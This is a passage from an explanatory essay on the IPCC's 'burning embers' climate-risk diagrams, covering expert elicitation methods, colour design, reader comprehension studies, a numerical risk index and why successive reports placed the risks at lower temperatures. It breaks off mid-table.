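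Flooding on crowded atoll islands, for instance, scores 5 today because high tides already flood large parts of some islands. The score rises to 8, 11 and then 14 over the next three steps. The nine scores are added without weighting, and the total can range from 0 to 75. The scale has an extra level at the top, called extremely high, because some places might already be at very high risk before the sea rises further.

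These are the totals for atoll islands and for wealthy coastal cities:

| Coast and response | Present | 43 cm | 84 cm | 110 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoll islands, little extra response | 18 | 29 | 41 | 53 |
| Atoll islands, maximum response | – | 22 | 34 | 43 |
| Wealthy cities, little extra response | 6 | 13 | 22 | 27 |
| Wealthy cities, maximum response | – | 6 | 7 | 12 |

A total of 18 counts as moderate risk, 34 as high and 53 as very high. The atoll total of 34 at 84 cm comes from 44 points for exposure and hazards, minus 4 for hard defences and 6 for relocation. Relocation at that level would mean moving more than three rows of buildings back from the shore, some to other islands or artificially raised ones. Restored ecosystems no longer help, because corals would struggle to keep up with the rising water and mangroves would lose their habitat.

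The method's main advantage is that readers can look up a score and dispute it. For example, the present score for hard defences on atoll islands is −2. Malé, the capital of the Maldives, has massive breakwaters and would score −4 on its own. South Tarawa in Kiribati has mostly poorly designed handmade walls and would score −2, and the main island of Tuvalu is similar. A reader concerned with Malé can see that the atoll ember overstates its present risk on this measure by two points.

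Published scores also let readers find mistakes. At 84 cm with maximum response, the table gives restored ecosystems on atolls a score of 0, but the written explanation gives them −1 on top of the −1 for existing efforts. A score of −2 would lower the total from 34 to 32. Those two points could change the risk level, since for other coasts in the same table a total of 30 counts as moderate to high and 33 as high.

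A larger problem is that cities and atolls were scored differently. In the atoll scores, better defences leave the flooding score unchanged and count only through their own negative score. In the city scores, maximum response at 84 cm cuts the flooding score from 7 to 2, and the defences also score −3. Scoring the cities in the same way as the atolls would give them a total of 21 instead of 7, only one point below their total with little extra response. Either convention is defensible on its own, since sea walls do reduce flooding. But different authors supplied the expertise for the two kinds of coast, and the diagram shows the results side by side as if they had used the same convention. Maximum response may do far more for rich cities than for atolls, but these totals are weak evidence that it does.

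Adding the scores is also a choice. Under the IPCC's definition, risk requires both a hazard and someone or something exposed to it. When scores are added, an empty coast with severe flooding, erosion and salinization could still get a high total. Multiplying hazard by exposure would avoid this, but it would make the result very sensitive to small changes in a score. Zommers and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate the relationship between the totals and actual risk.

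The totals also leave out some known dangers. The projections of local sea level don't account for land sinking as people pump out water, oil or gas, which is important in many deltas and large cities. When the IPCC reprinted these embers in its 2023 synthesis report, it added that risk levels could have been higher if the assessment had included other changes in extreme sea levels, such as those from stronger cyclones.

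### What the standard methods protect against

Researchers in medicine and other fields have used expert elicitation for decades and have developed several standard methods. These differ mainly in which human weakness they focus on correcting. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, regards experts' probability judgements as a possible addition to other evidence in policy decisions.

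In the **Delphi method**, experts answer a questionnaire privately, see an anonymous summary of everybody's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The organisers then combine the final answers statistically. A senior professor's view counts for no more than anyone else's, because the answers are anonymous. The repeated rounds also help against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thought of. With embers, an expert who has just put the first transition at 0.8°C may place the next one too close to it.

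**The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF)** brings together about six to ten experts and a trained facilitator. The experts first learn to express uncertainty as probabilities, then make their judgements privately. Next, they discuss their differences and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF is good at uncovering misunderstandings, such as two experts using different definitions of a limit to adaptation, but it depends on the facilitator to keep confident speakers from dominating.

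**The Classical Model** tests experts by asking them, before or alongside the real questions, others whose answers the organisers already know. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets a calibration score for statistical accuracy and a separate score for how informative the answers are. An expert whose ranges are too narrow will miss the truth too often and score badly on calibration, while one who gives very wide ranges will score badly on informativeness. The two scores together determine how much weight each expert gets. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues applied this method to ice sheet melting, with panels of 13 and 9 experts, and gave no weight to those whose accuracy fell below a cutoff.

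The choice of method can change the result. Suppose eight experts put a transition at 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.0°C. A Delphi exercise that reports the median would give 1.2°C, and one that reports the average would give 1.35°C. If the two experts near 2°C earned half the total weight through their answers to test questions, the weighted average would be 1.55°C. (The real Classical Model combines whole probability distributions, but the effect is the same.) In a SHELF meeting, the group might discover that only those two had considered food storage and trade, and everyone might then revise their estimates.

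| Method | Main protection | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Dominant voices; anchoring on one's own first answer | Experts may drift to the middle without debating the evidence |
| SHELF | Misunderstandings; poor use of probabilities | Confident speakers can still sway the group |
| Classical Model | Poor calibration | Experts don't learn from one another; good test questions are hard to write |
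| 2019 land report | Dominant voices and anchoring in the private rounds; misunderstandings in the discussion | No test of calibration |
| 2019 ocean report | Reasoning that nobody can trace | No independent rounds, so the spread of opinion is unknown |

The land team combined Delphi's anonymous rounds with a SHELF-style discussion. The ocean team used a standard set of measures but no formal elicitation method. Neither procedure included test questions, so neither could show whether its experts were generally overconfident.

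Applying the Classical Model to embers would not be simple, because the risk level is partly a judgement and so nobody can measure the "true" temperature at which risk becomes high. Experts could instead answer test questions about measurable things, such as past crop losses in a given region, but accuracy there doesn't guarantee good judgement about what counts as severe. The model would better suit the step before colours are assigned, when experts estimate how many people or hectares a given warming will harm. A team could then apply agreed criteria to those estimates.

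Reviews have found no single method that is best for every purpose. Zommers and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches of 2019, with several experts scoring a standard set of measures independently over several rounds and then discussing their reasons. They also recommend using a moderator who is neither a chapter author nor one of the experts, and publishing the protocol before starting. This takes time and money, and IPCC authors are spread across many time zones and have few days together.

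### The 2022 chapters and what is still missing

The chapters of the 2022 report adopted the rounds of individual judgement and group discussion gradually and unevenly. The Europe chapter also used them for adaptation. According to Marbaix and colleagues, it first rated individual measures as low, medium or high in effectiveness, using the literature and a group exercise with several rounds of judgement (they cite Muccione and colleagues, 2024). It then assessed how far combinations of these measures would reduce the risk. This is better than assuming a general "high adaptation", because a reader can ask which measures the bar includes.

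Other chapters based their levels of adaptation on scenarios of social and economic development. They often treated the scenario with effective government and low population growth as high adaptation, but some of the low-adaptation embers in the Europe chapter are based on studies of that same scenario. Two embers with opposite labels can therefore share the same assumptions about society.

The IPCC has published the numbers for its embers since 2018, but not always the reasons for them. In 2022 some chapters, including the one on Europe, explained each ember and transition individually. Others, such as the health chapter, discussed the risks in the text and presented the embers more or less separately. Marbaix and colleagues found that in some cases the details may be available only to people with the private records of the elicitation. When they compiled all the embers into a database,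 they had to leave two out of their analysis because the published information was incomplete or appeared inconsistent.

Teams also need to record how they converted other measurements to global warming. Studies of marine life often use sea-surface temperature, which rises more slowly than the global average. The 2019 ocean report multiplied sea-surface warming by 1.44 to get global warming, and the 2022 report reused some of those embers unchanged. Twentieth-century observations suggest a factor of about 1.25, while in climate models it can reach roughly 1.5. A transition at 1°C of sea-surface warming would appear on the diagram at 1.44°C using the report's factor and at 1.25°C using the observed one. Marbaix and colleagues kept 1.44 because embers rely mainly on model projections, but a difference of 0.2°C is larger than the whole first transition in the food-stability ember.

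There is some evidence that the judgements are repeatable. The ocean report reassessed the 2018 report's ember for mangroves a year later and changed the numbers only slightly. Marbaix and colleagues averaged the embers from the latest cycle of reports and found that risk rises by about one level for each additional degree of warming near 1.5 to 2°C. An earlier analysis of the 2014 embers had found the same. But these assessments drew on much of the same literature, and IPCC authors know one another's earlier work, so we should expect some agreement. A stronger test would give two panels the same papers and criteria, keep them apart, and compare the temperatures they choose.

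## Drawing the figure and what readers understand from it

IPCC authors draw the diagram after they have settled the temperatures of the transitions. The 2001 report printed the first diagram twice, in shades of grey in the chapter and in colour in the summary for policymakers. The coloured version became well known, and its design has changed little since.

### Choosing the colours

The diagrams use the colours of a traffic light, except green. Fisheries managers, food companies and health services use traffic-light colours to guide decisions, and Zommers and colleagues report that the Second World Climate Conference discussed long-term climate targets in these colours in 1990. The 2001 diagram has no green because green would have made the bottom of each bar look safe. It uses white for neutral or small effects.

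White also lets readers with a grey printout see the risk rising, because white, yellow and red get darker in that order. Green would have broken the sequence, since it usually prints darker than yellow. But white looks like blank paper, so a reader can easily take "undetectable" to mean "no risk".

The IPCC added purple to the top of the diagram's colour scale in 2014. Martin Mahony, who has studied the diagram's history, compared the change in a blog post that year to the weather maps of a recent Australian heatwave, when meteorologists ran out of colours for the high temperatures. Red was the worst rating in 2001 but has been the second worst since 2014, and someone comparing the two diagrams may not notice that its meaning has changed. Zommers and colleagues therefore want future diagrams to use consistent colours and drawing methods.

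The authors blended the colours rather than giving them hard edges because they regarded temperature as only an approximate indicator of when impacts might occur and didn't want to define absolute thresholds. A hard edge at 2°C would have suggested a real difference between 1.9 and 2.1°C that the evidence did not support.

### Three meanings of a gradient

Smooth shading avoids suggesting a false threshold, but readers have to guess what the gradual change in color represents. It could be the amount of harm, the probability of an event, or the experts' uncertainty about where an abrupt change occurs.

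Coral loss is mostly a case of growing harm. A single reef can die within a couple of years, as parts of the Great Barrier Reef have done. But reefs fail at different temperatures, so the worldwide loss builds up with warming, and halfway through the gradient some reefs have died and others remain.

Warming changes the probability that the Arctic Ocean will be practically free of ice in any given September.

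The collapse of an ice sheet may become unavoidable beyond a certain temperature, but nobody knows what that temperature is. Ice sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most 2°C warmer than before industrialization. This suggests that the threshold for long-lasting warmth is below 2°C, but not how far below. Shading across the possible range shows uncertainty about the threshold, and the ice could change abruptly at any temperature within that range.

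| What the gradient stands for | Example | Halfway between two colours | If researchers had perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that grows with warming | Worldwide loss of coral reefs | Part of the loss has occurred | The gradient would remain |
| An event that becomes more frequent | Arctic Ocean nearly free of ice in September | The event occurs in some years | The gradient would remain |
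| An abrupt change at an unknown temperature | Collapse of an ice sheet | The collapse may or may not have become unavoidable | The gradient would shrink to a line |

The difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on avoiding a tenth of a degree. Suppose, for illustration, that an ice sheet's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2°C. Holding warming to 1.5°C instead of 1.6°C would then cut the chance of passing it from 60 to 50 per cent. This would save the ice sheet if the real threshold is 1.55°C, but would make no difference to it if the threshold is 1.3°C. Avoiding that tenth of a degree would save some reefs in either case.

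Most embers mix these meanings. The ember for unique and threatened systems, for example, covers both reefs and sea ice, and the confidence dots don't distinguish the meanings. A designer could distinguish them with different patterns, or with a line of text beside each transition stating what changes along it.

Solid colour can mislead too. Marbaix and colleagues point out that the diagrams cannot show risk growing within one level. In the more favourable of the land report's two scenarios, for instance, the ember for desertification is yellow at both 1.5 and 3°C, although about a fifth more people are exposed and vulnerable to water scarcity at the higher temperature. A long band of one colour looks as if risk has stopped rising, when it may only mean that the harm has not yet reached the next level.

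### How people read IPCC figures

Hardly anyone seems to have tested how people read the embers. Lorenzoni and Harold review the research on IPCC graphics in *Visuals*. The comprehension studies they describe used other figures, and the research has mainly dealt with the physical science. The IPCC did gather feedback from users while drafting the figures for its special reports on 1.5°C and on land, both of which contain embers. This was part of a move towards designing figures with professional designers, cognitive scientists and users, described in *Co-designing engaging and accessible data visualisations* (Morelli, Johansen and colleagues, 2021). Such feedback can improve a draft, but it doesn't measure how many readers misunderstand the finished figure.

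Of the figures tested in published studies, the one most like an ember comes from the health chapter of the 2014 report. It shows how badly climate change would affect eight areas of health at different levels of warming, and how much adaptation could help. Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues (2020), in *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding*, showed it to 110 people from 54 countries who worked on climate for governments, environmental agencies and non-governmental organisations, and to 33 junior German diplomats. They asked both groups where adaptation could reduce the risk most in a world 4°C warmer, and gave them four answers to choose from. Undernutrition, the correct answer, was chosen by 76 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the diplomats.

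The participants did much worse on a second figure from the same chapter, about extreme heat. Its bars showed how many years would pass between hot days that used to come once in 20 years, so a lower bar meant more frequent heat. Only 41 per cent of the first group and 46 per cent of the diplomats correctly identified which of four regions would have such days most often. The most common mistake was choosing northern Europe, the region with the highest bar and the least frequent heat, as 59 of the 143 participants did. Many who answered incorrectly were confident in their answer.

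Fischer and colleagues conclude that people expect higher to mean more. The second figure was also more complicated, so the reversed scale may not explain the whole gap. Only 11 per cent of the people invited for the first group completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

The embers mostly follow the rule, since higher on the bar means both more warming and deeper colour. A table of the same transitions breaks it, because "very high risk at 4°C" sounds worse than "very high risk at 2°C", even though the system that reaches very high risk at 2°C is more sensitive. Anyone who publishes the numbers without the diagram should explain this.

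Later results are more encouraging. *People can understand IPCC visuals and are not influenced by colors* (Battocletti, 2023) tested figures from the 2021 Working Group I report on 977 people in the United States. Respondents answered close to 70 per cent of the questions correctly on each of two figures. Seven of the nine questions on the first figure, a chart of changes in heat, rain and drought by region, were true or false, so guessing alone would have scored about 44 per cent.

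Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the question. When asked whether hot extremes had increased in most regions, 94 per cent answered correctly, but only 53 per cent did so when asked about the IPCC's confidence that humans had contributed to the changes, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Readers may therefore also misunderstand the confidence dots in the embers diagrams, which give information that the colours cannot.

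Battocletti also tested a chart that marked every harmful change red and every beneficial one green. This made no overall difference to understanding, worry about climate change or views on policy, although Republicans understood the recoloured chart better. In a second study, 1,169 people saw a chart of emissions scenarios in either the IPCC's colours or less intuitive ones from the *Financial Times*, and they understood both equally well. But readers of these charts can also learn the result from a legend, a label or the height of a line, whereas an ember shows it through colour, so the choice of colours could matter more in an ember.

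Uncertainty is harder to read than size or direction. Lorenzoni and Harold describe interviews by McMahon and colleagues about an IPCC graph of future temperatures, which showed uncertainty about how much greenhouse gas people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. The interviewees, who resembled the IPCC's intended readers, attributed most of the uncertainty to the climate models and largely missed the part that depends on emissions. The blur between colours in an ember has even more sources, including the experts' own judgement, and the figure doesn't label any of them.

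Readers also differ in what they look for. Schuster, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Being Simple on Complex Issues*, asked 17 experts and 12 laypeople for the main message of two news graphics adapted from IPCC figures. The experts tended to give short, general conclusions, while the laypeople gave longer, more detailed answers. Many people never see the original figures. Schuster and colleagues found 47 data graphics in 132 online news articles about the 2021 report, and 34 of these were modified or redrawn versions of the IPCC's. A newspaper that redraws an ember could easily leave out its confidence dots.

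Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Constructive Scientific Methodology to Improve Climate Figures from IPCC*, propose a way to test such changes. The IPCC would state what a reader should learn from a figure, and researchers would turn those aims into a scored test. A new design would count as an improvement only if comparable readers scored higher with it, and scientists would check that it stayed faithful to the original. For the embers, a test could include these questions:

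- Does a colour halfway between red and purple mean a 50 per cent chance of disaster? (No.)
- Does a narrow transition always rest on better evidence than a wide one? (No, the dots show the confidence.)
- If a bar is solid red from 2 to 3°C, is the risk the same at both temperatures? (Not necessarily.)

### Colour, judgement and authority

The colour on an ember combines judgements about how strong the evidence is and how bad the harm would be. Mahony asks whether anyone can clearly separate the two, and whether a figure could show the separation if they did. He sees the blurred colours as partly expressing doubt about "our ability to make defensible judgements about what those risks actually mean". If he is right, some of the blur would remain no matter how much researchers learned about reefs and ice sheets.

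In *The colour of risk*, Mahony and Hulme (2012) traced how the diagram became a new convention for picturing climate risk and a prominent part of the public debate. Mahony's longer 2015 study found, according to Lorenzoni and Harold, that people embraced or rejected the figure's thresholds for a range of political objectives. Even before the first version came out, reviewers for the US government questioned how subjective it was, and the German government worried that it placed the harm too far in the future.

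These arguments matter because a coloured chart persuades in ways that a paragraph doesn't. After governments kept the figure out of the 2007 summary, Stephen Schneider, the first author of that year's chapter on key vulnerabilities, wrote that words are less powerful than "a colourful, iconic chart". A second study by McMahon and colleagues found that people associate graphs and maps more closely with scientific authority than with less technical-looking images. An ember's temperature scale and smooth shading make it look like a plot of measurements, although its authors decided the position of each colour by discussion.

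People who use the figure sometimes overlook the cautions in the original text. In 2004 Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea calculated the chances of avoiding dangerous climate change, using the embers' transitions from yellow to red as data points for where danger begins, although the 2001 report had said that the shading did not define absolute thresholds. When governments were approving the 2014 summary, they argued over which policy targets, such as 1.5 or 2°C, to mark on the diagram with dotted lines. The UK proposed removing all the lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.

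The diagram's makers answer such criticism by pointing out that they kept five separate bars so that readers could weigh the categories for themselves, and that they later added confidence levels. Zommers and colleagues accept that the early methods were poorly documented, but argue that the 2019 procedures made the judgements easier to trace and less open to bias.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody could check the judgements, but a weaker one to Mahony's question, because deciding what counts as "severe" still depends on values, however well the vote is documented. Marbaix and colleagues, who make these diagrams, write that the relative importance of different risks depends on value judgements. A figure can at least be open about this by printing the test for each colour beside the bars.

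### Turning colours into numbers

Researchers need numbers instead of colours to average many embers. Marbaix and colleagues use a risk index, an earlier version of which appeared in the UN's 2013–15 review of its climate goal. In the index, undetectable risk is 0, moderate is 1, high is 2 and very high is 3, and fractions represent the blends between these levels.

The ember for unique and threatened systems shows how this works. In its transition from high to very high risk, the index is 2 at the start (1.2°C), 2.5 at the median (1.5°C) and 3 at the end (2.0°C), and straight lines between these points give the rest:

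- At 1.4°C, the index is 2 + 0.5 × (1.4 − 1.2) / (1.5 − 1.2) = 2.33.
- At 1.7°C, it is 2.5 + 0.5 × (1.7 − 1.5) / (2.0 − 1.5) = 2.7.

At 2°C this ember is at 3, extreme weather at 2.5, the distribution of impacts at 2 and global aggregate impacts at 1.5. The four average 2.25, a little above the "high" risk level.

The objection to this average is that it counts high risk as exactly twice as bad as moderate risk. Nothing in the tests for the levels supports that ratio, and O'Neill and colleagues had described the scale as non-linear. Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention scales on which risk grows quadratically or exponentially, but they think any choice would be partly arbitrary. The choice can change a comparison, as with these two invented regions:

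| Measure | Region A: high, high, high | Region B: moderate, high, very high |
|---|---|---|
| Average, levels counted as 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, levels counted as 0, 1, 4, 9 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Median | High | High |

The regions tie on the first scale, but region B is worse on the second. The median depends only on the order of the levels, so it is the same on both scales. This makes it a safer summary, but it doesn't reflect how bad the worst risk in region B is.

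The average has another weakness at high temperatures. An ember that has reached 3 cannot go higher, so it stops raising the average even if the harm keeps growing. Beyond about 2 to 2.5°C, more than a tenth of the assessed risks are already at the top of the scale.

Marbaix and colleagues applied the index to 121 embers from the reports of 2018 to 2022, leaving out the five reasons for concern and all cases that assumed high adaptation. They found that half of the assessed risks pass from moderate to high between 1.5°C and 2°C in embers for single regions, and between 1.5°C and 2.3°C in embers for the whole world.

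This result describes the median ember, which is at moderate risk at 1.5°C and at high risk by 2 to 2.3°C. It does not mean that half of the embers make the whole change from moderate to high within that range. At 1.5°C, about a third of the risks are already at least halfway from moderate to high, and a little under a tenth are at least halfway from high to very high.

The result also depends on which risks have embers. Most chapter authors drew them for risks they had selected as severe, and none drew any specifically for Asia or South America. A danger common to several regions counts several times among the regional embers but only once among the global ones, which may partly explain why the regional group shows higher risk. The results hardly changed when Marbaix and colleagues gave equal weight to each chapter instead of each ember. The median ember is also close to the IPCC's separate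 embers for the distribution of impacts and for global aggregate impacts, which is reassuring, although the two assessments share much of their evidence.

With high adaptation, the median risk to people and to the services they get from ecosystems starts to become high at about 0.5°C more warming, and the transition is complete at about 1°C more. This comparison is rougher than the main result because the IPCC assessed only about a quarter of the risks at more than one level of adaptation, and did not assess some of the high-adaptation cases above 2°C.

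## How successive reports moved the risks to lower temperatures

The median ember describes the reports of 2018 to 2022, and most of its colours began at higher temperatures in 2001. Zommers and colleagues compared the five reasons for concern across the reports up to 2018 and found that, in most cases, the assessed risk at a given temperature rose with each new assessment. The biggest change came between the 2001 and 2007 assessments. By 2014 the pattern was so familiar that Martin Mahony summed up the new diagram's headline, like those of earlier updates, as "it's worse than we thought".

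### What moved, and by how much

The table compares earlier placements with those of 2022. An asterisk marks a value measured from the colours in an old figure, a method that adds an error of about 0.1°C. The 2009 diagram shows the judgements of the 2007 report.

| Reason for concern | Earlier reports | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Change to high risk fairly stable up to 2018 | High: 0.7–1.2°C. Very high: 1.2–2.0°C |
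| Extreme weather events | Lower in 2009 than in 2001, then slightly higher in 2014 | Halfway from high to very high at 2.0°C |
| Distribution of impacts | Change to high risk fairly stable up to 2018. Very high: around 4.6°C in 2014 | Change to high complete at 2.0°C |
| Global aggregate impacts | Still moderate at about 1.6°C in 2014 | Halfway from moderate to high at 2.0°C. Very high: 2.5–4.5°C |
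| Large-scale singular events | High: about 5.5°C* in 2001, below 2°C* in 2018 | Change to high starts at 1.5°C, up from 1.0°C* in 2018 |

There are no entries for very high risk before 2014 because the scale stopped at red.

Zommers and colleagues also cite a study that averaged the midpoints of each ember's change from moderate to high risk. The average fell by 1.35°C, from 2.85°C in the 2001 diagram to 1.5°C in the 2007 assessment. A large drop in one ember can lower the average even if the others stay where they are, and the ember for large-scale singular events started so high in 2001 that it had much further to fall than the rest.

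The next large shift came between 2014 and 2022. The IPCC's *Figure SPM.4*, in the 2023 synthesis report, shows the 2014 embers as thin bars beside thick ones for 2022. Lines join the midpoints of the transition from moderate to high risk, and generally slope down towards lower temperatures. Marbaix and colleagues put several of these shifts at roughly 1°C. *Reasons for concern*, a guide from the Met Office, the UK's weather service, also reports that many risks are higher at a given level of warming than the IPCC had previously assessed.

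This comparison leaves out the 2018 embers. A reader looking only at the thin and thick bars sees a single downward step and can't tell that one of the five went lower in 2018 and then came partway back up.

### The diagram that was missing from the 2007 report

According to Zommers and colleagues, early versions of the 2007 report had a placeholder for a new diagram. But the published report had no updated embers for the reasons for concern, either in the chapter on key vulnerabilities or in the Working Group II summary for policymakers. It gave the new judgements in words instead.

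Some scientists and governments had objected to the figure. Stephen Schneider described the dispute in his 2009 memoir *Science as a Contact Sport*, in a passage that Mahony quotes. Schneider named the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the main opponents. Some scientists from other countries thought the coloured gradients were too subjective. Many delegates from Europe, Canada, New Zealand and small island states wanted the diagram included.

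Press accounts from the time agree with him. Grist, an environmental news site, repeated the same list of four countries from a report by the journalist Andrew Revkin. *Climate ‘Embers’ Burning Brighter* (2009), a blog post, also mentions both the scientists who found the colour bars too vague or subjective and the governments that objected to the artwork.

These accounts may not be independent. Schneider had worked on the chapter and wanted the figure published, and Revkin was reporting what others had told him. Schneider also described the four governments as "fossil-fuel dependent and producing nations", which suggests an economic motive but doesn't prove one. Having the four governments' own explanations would be fairer to them.

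Subjectivity can't have been the whole problem, because the governments approved the same judgements in written form. But the diagram required more precision than the text, because it had to show the change to red at a particular temperature rather than just state that a risk was higher than the 2001 report found. A government could accept that the risk was higher and still doubt the exact temperatures.

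The dispute was mainly about the summary, and coloured diagrams in the style of the embers did appear elsewhere in the same 2007 report. One chapter showed the risk to different ecosystems along two paths of future warming, and a simplified version of that figure went into the report's technical summary. Another chapter showed how vulnerable several economic sectors would be under different emissions scenarios, and how far they could cope. These were the first such figures for specific sectors and forerunners of the narrower embers that now make up most of the total.

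Smith and colleagues published the missing diagram in a scientific journal in March 2009. Nine of the paper's fifteen authors were among the eleven listed in the 2007 chapter's citation, and they were presenting the same assessment. The journal's reviewers had checked the diagram, but governments had not approved it as an IPCC figure. Researchers who compare the reports now treat it as the diagram for 2007, and the *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts* (2023) includes it on that basis.

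### Large-scale singular events

The ember for large-scale singular events has moved the furthest. High risk began at about 5.5°C in the 2001 report and below 2°C in the 2018 report.

The 2001 figure of 5.5°C was less precise than it looks. Measured from that report's own baseline of 1990, it is a warming of 4.9°C. The highest of the report's broad ranges of evidence was "more than 3°C", or more than 3.6°C above the late nineteenth century, so the start of red fell well inside a range with no upper limit. Even if the figure were read only as "somewhere above 3.6°C", the 2018 placement would be at least 1.6°C lower, so coarse evidence in 2001 can explain only part of the fall.

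Ice sheets account for much of the rest of the shift. The main new evidence in the 2014 report was that ice sheets shrank during the last warm period between ice ages. Because ice had been lost at 2°C of warming or less, it was hard to keep rating the risk of losing an ice sheet as low up to 5°C. But that warm period lasted for thousands of years, so it is better evidence of how much ice can eventually melt than of what will happen this century. The 2014 report allowed for this by judging that people could adapt if the loss was slow enough.

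Observations after 2014 suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of marine ice-sheet instability. Much of this ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches deeper ground where the ice is thicker, and thicker ice flows into the sea faster. The retreat can then continue even if the ocean stops warming.

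The 2018 authors considered three findings about the ocean as well:

- The large Atlantic current that carries warm water northwards was slowing down. Its shutdown had been one of the original examples in this category.
- There was new research on El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall and temperature over much of the world.
- There was also new research on the role of the Southern Ocean in the carbon cycle. It absorbs carbon dioxide, and if it absorbed less, more would stay in the air.

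These findings and the ice-sheet evidence led to the conclusion that risk had increased at lower temperatures. None of them shows a clear temperature at which risk turns from moderate to high, so placing that transition was still a matter of judgement.

In 2022 the IPCC moved the start of this transition from 1.0°C back up to 1.5°C. According to the published dataset's notes, this was most probably due at least in part to a new assessment of the risks from ice sheets. The 2022 start is still far below the 2001 level, but a shift of half a degree in four years shows how much this ember depends on ice-sheet research, which is difficult. In 2014 the IPCC had given the ember only medium confidence because nobody could say when the ice would be lost.

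### Testing the explanations

The colours may have moved because researchers corrected the temperature record, the IPCC changed its definitions, different people made the judgements, or new evidence came in.

**Revised temperature records** are the easiest explanation to test because their effect has a known size. Between the 2014 and 2022 reports, researchers corrected biases in the measurements and found better ways to handle regions with few weather stations. These changes added 0.08°C to the estimate of warming up to the same point in the recent past. The correction is less than a tenth of the larger changes in the embers, and it raises the temperatures at which risks appear, whereas the embers moved to lower ones. Damage that the 2014 report placed at 1.60°C would belong at 1.68°C on the newer record. If an ember's transition dropped by 1°C between the two reports, the drop on a consistent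 record is 1.08°C.

Another measurement problem is that climate models usually report air temperature over the oceans, while the historical record uses water temperature. The IPCC treats the two as roughly equal, with an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, or 0.2°C at 2°C of warming. This uncertainty is also much too small to explain the shift.

Changed definitions had a larger effect, but in the clearest case the shift was again towards higher temperatures. Risk levels for extreme weather moved up slightly in 2014, when the IPCC began to require attribution to climate change for the first colour. Zommers and colleagues suggest that clearer criteria for judging risk and more precise handling of temperatures may also have contributed. The shift does not mean that heatwaves or floods had become less dangerous since 2009.

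New tests for the lower colours can't explain the later fall either, since the IPCC used the same tests for white and yellow in 2022 as in 2014. Definitions may have contributed more to the first big shift, because the IPCC had a list of criteria in 2007 that it lacked in 2001. Two of those criteria, timing and irreversibility, draw attention to harms that may be far off but that nobody can undo, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

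**A change of authors** is harder to rule out as an explanation. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the 2007 chapter had worked on the 2001 chapter, and the largest shift came between those two reports. A group that worried more about climate change, or that read "high risk" more broadly, could have moved the transitions to lower temperatures without any new evidence. But the leadership changed less than these numbers suggest, because Joel Smith was the first-named author of the 2001 chapter, worked on the 2007 chapter, and was the first-named author of the 2009 paper.

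Some of the same people worked on the later reports too. Two of the fourteen authors named in the 2022 chapter's citation, Brian O'Neill and Rachel Warren, were also among the seven named in the 2014 chapter's citation. *Key Risks Across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, 2022) lists Michael Oppenheimer, who helped write the 2007 chapter and led the 2014 one, as a review editor in 2022. This overlap makes it less likely that each change merely reflected a new group's preferences. It also means that the groups were not independent, so their agreement on the direction of change is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups.

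**New evidence** explains the change from 2014 to 2022, according to the IPCC. Zommers and colleagues think it also accounts for most of the differences between the earlier reports. They point to how much more researchers knew by 2007 about which regions and sectors were most at risk, especially in Africa, and about changes in extreme weather and the damage it did. The world also warmed by about 0.19°C between the 2014 and 2022 assessments, so the later assessment could draw on observed effects at temperatures for which the earlier one had only projections.

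New evidence can also support a transition without moving it. Between 2007 and 2014, researchers learned how warming and acidification together damage corals over the long term. The transition to high risk for unique and threatened systems stayed at about the same temperature, but the IPCC had stronger evidence for it.

New evidence is probably the main cause, but nobody has measured how much of the change it explains. Zommers and colleagues say that a full analysis of the causes was beyond the scope of their paper, and several of them had helped to make the diagrams they were comparing. A direct test would be to give a present-day panel only the studies available in 2001 and ask it to place the transitions. If the panel put high risk for singular events near 5.5°C, the later evidence would explain the change. If it chose 3°C, much of the change would have to come from differences in who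 made the judgments or in the definitions they used.

### Were the earlier panels too cautious?

A good estimate already includes everything its maker has reason to expect, so later revisions should be as likely to raise it as to lower it. A forecaster who can predict the next cut should make it now. By this standard, the repeated lowering of the temperatures at which the embers diagrams show a given level of risk suggests that the earlier panels set those temperatures too high.

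The statistical evidence that revisions tend to move the risks to lower temperatures is fairly weak. There have been four revisions since 2001. If each were equally likely to raise or lower the temperatures, all four would lower them one time in sixteen. The changes to the five embers don't count as twenty separate trials, because the embers share authors and much of their evidence. Extreme weather also moved to a higher temperature in 2014, as did the start of high risk for singular events in 2022.

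At least one government, Germany's, objected to the 2001 diagram at the time, and findings in later reports supported its objection on singular events. Because the objection came before those findings, it is better evidence of excess caution than hindsight alone. But governments sent in many comments, and the fact that one was later supported doesn't show that the authors should have known to accept it.

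Political pressure is another possible source of caution. The four governments that opposed the 2007 figure had reasons to prefer a milder message, and authors who expect such opposition might soften their judgements in advance. Such softening would be hard to observe. Although the governments kept the figure out in 2007, they approved a text that put the risks at lower temperatures than in 2001.

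A general habit of caution would also have affected all the embers similarly, but the revisions differed widely. Up to 2018, the temperature at which risk became high stayed fairly stable for unique and threatened systems and for the distribution of impacts, but fell by more than 3.5°C for singular events. Singular events had the least early evidence, so this pattern fits a lack of knowledge at least as well as it fits caution.

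The way the scale works can produce a steady fall too, even if every author is unbiased. Imagine a category that contains many possible harms, each of which becomes severe at some temperature between 1 and 4°C, with every temperature in that range equally likely. The panel turns the bar red at the lowest temperature at which it knows of a severe harm. With *n* harms studied, that temperature will on average be 1 + 3/(*n* + 1):

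| Harms studied | Average temperature at which the bar turns red |
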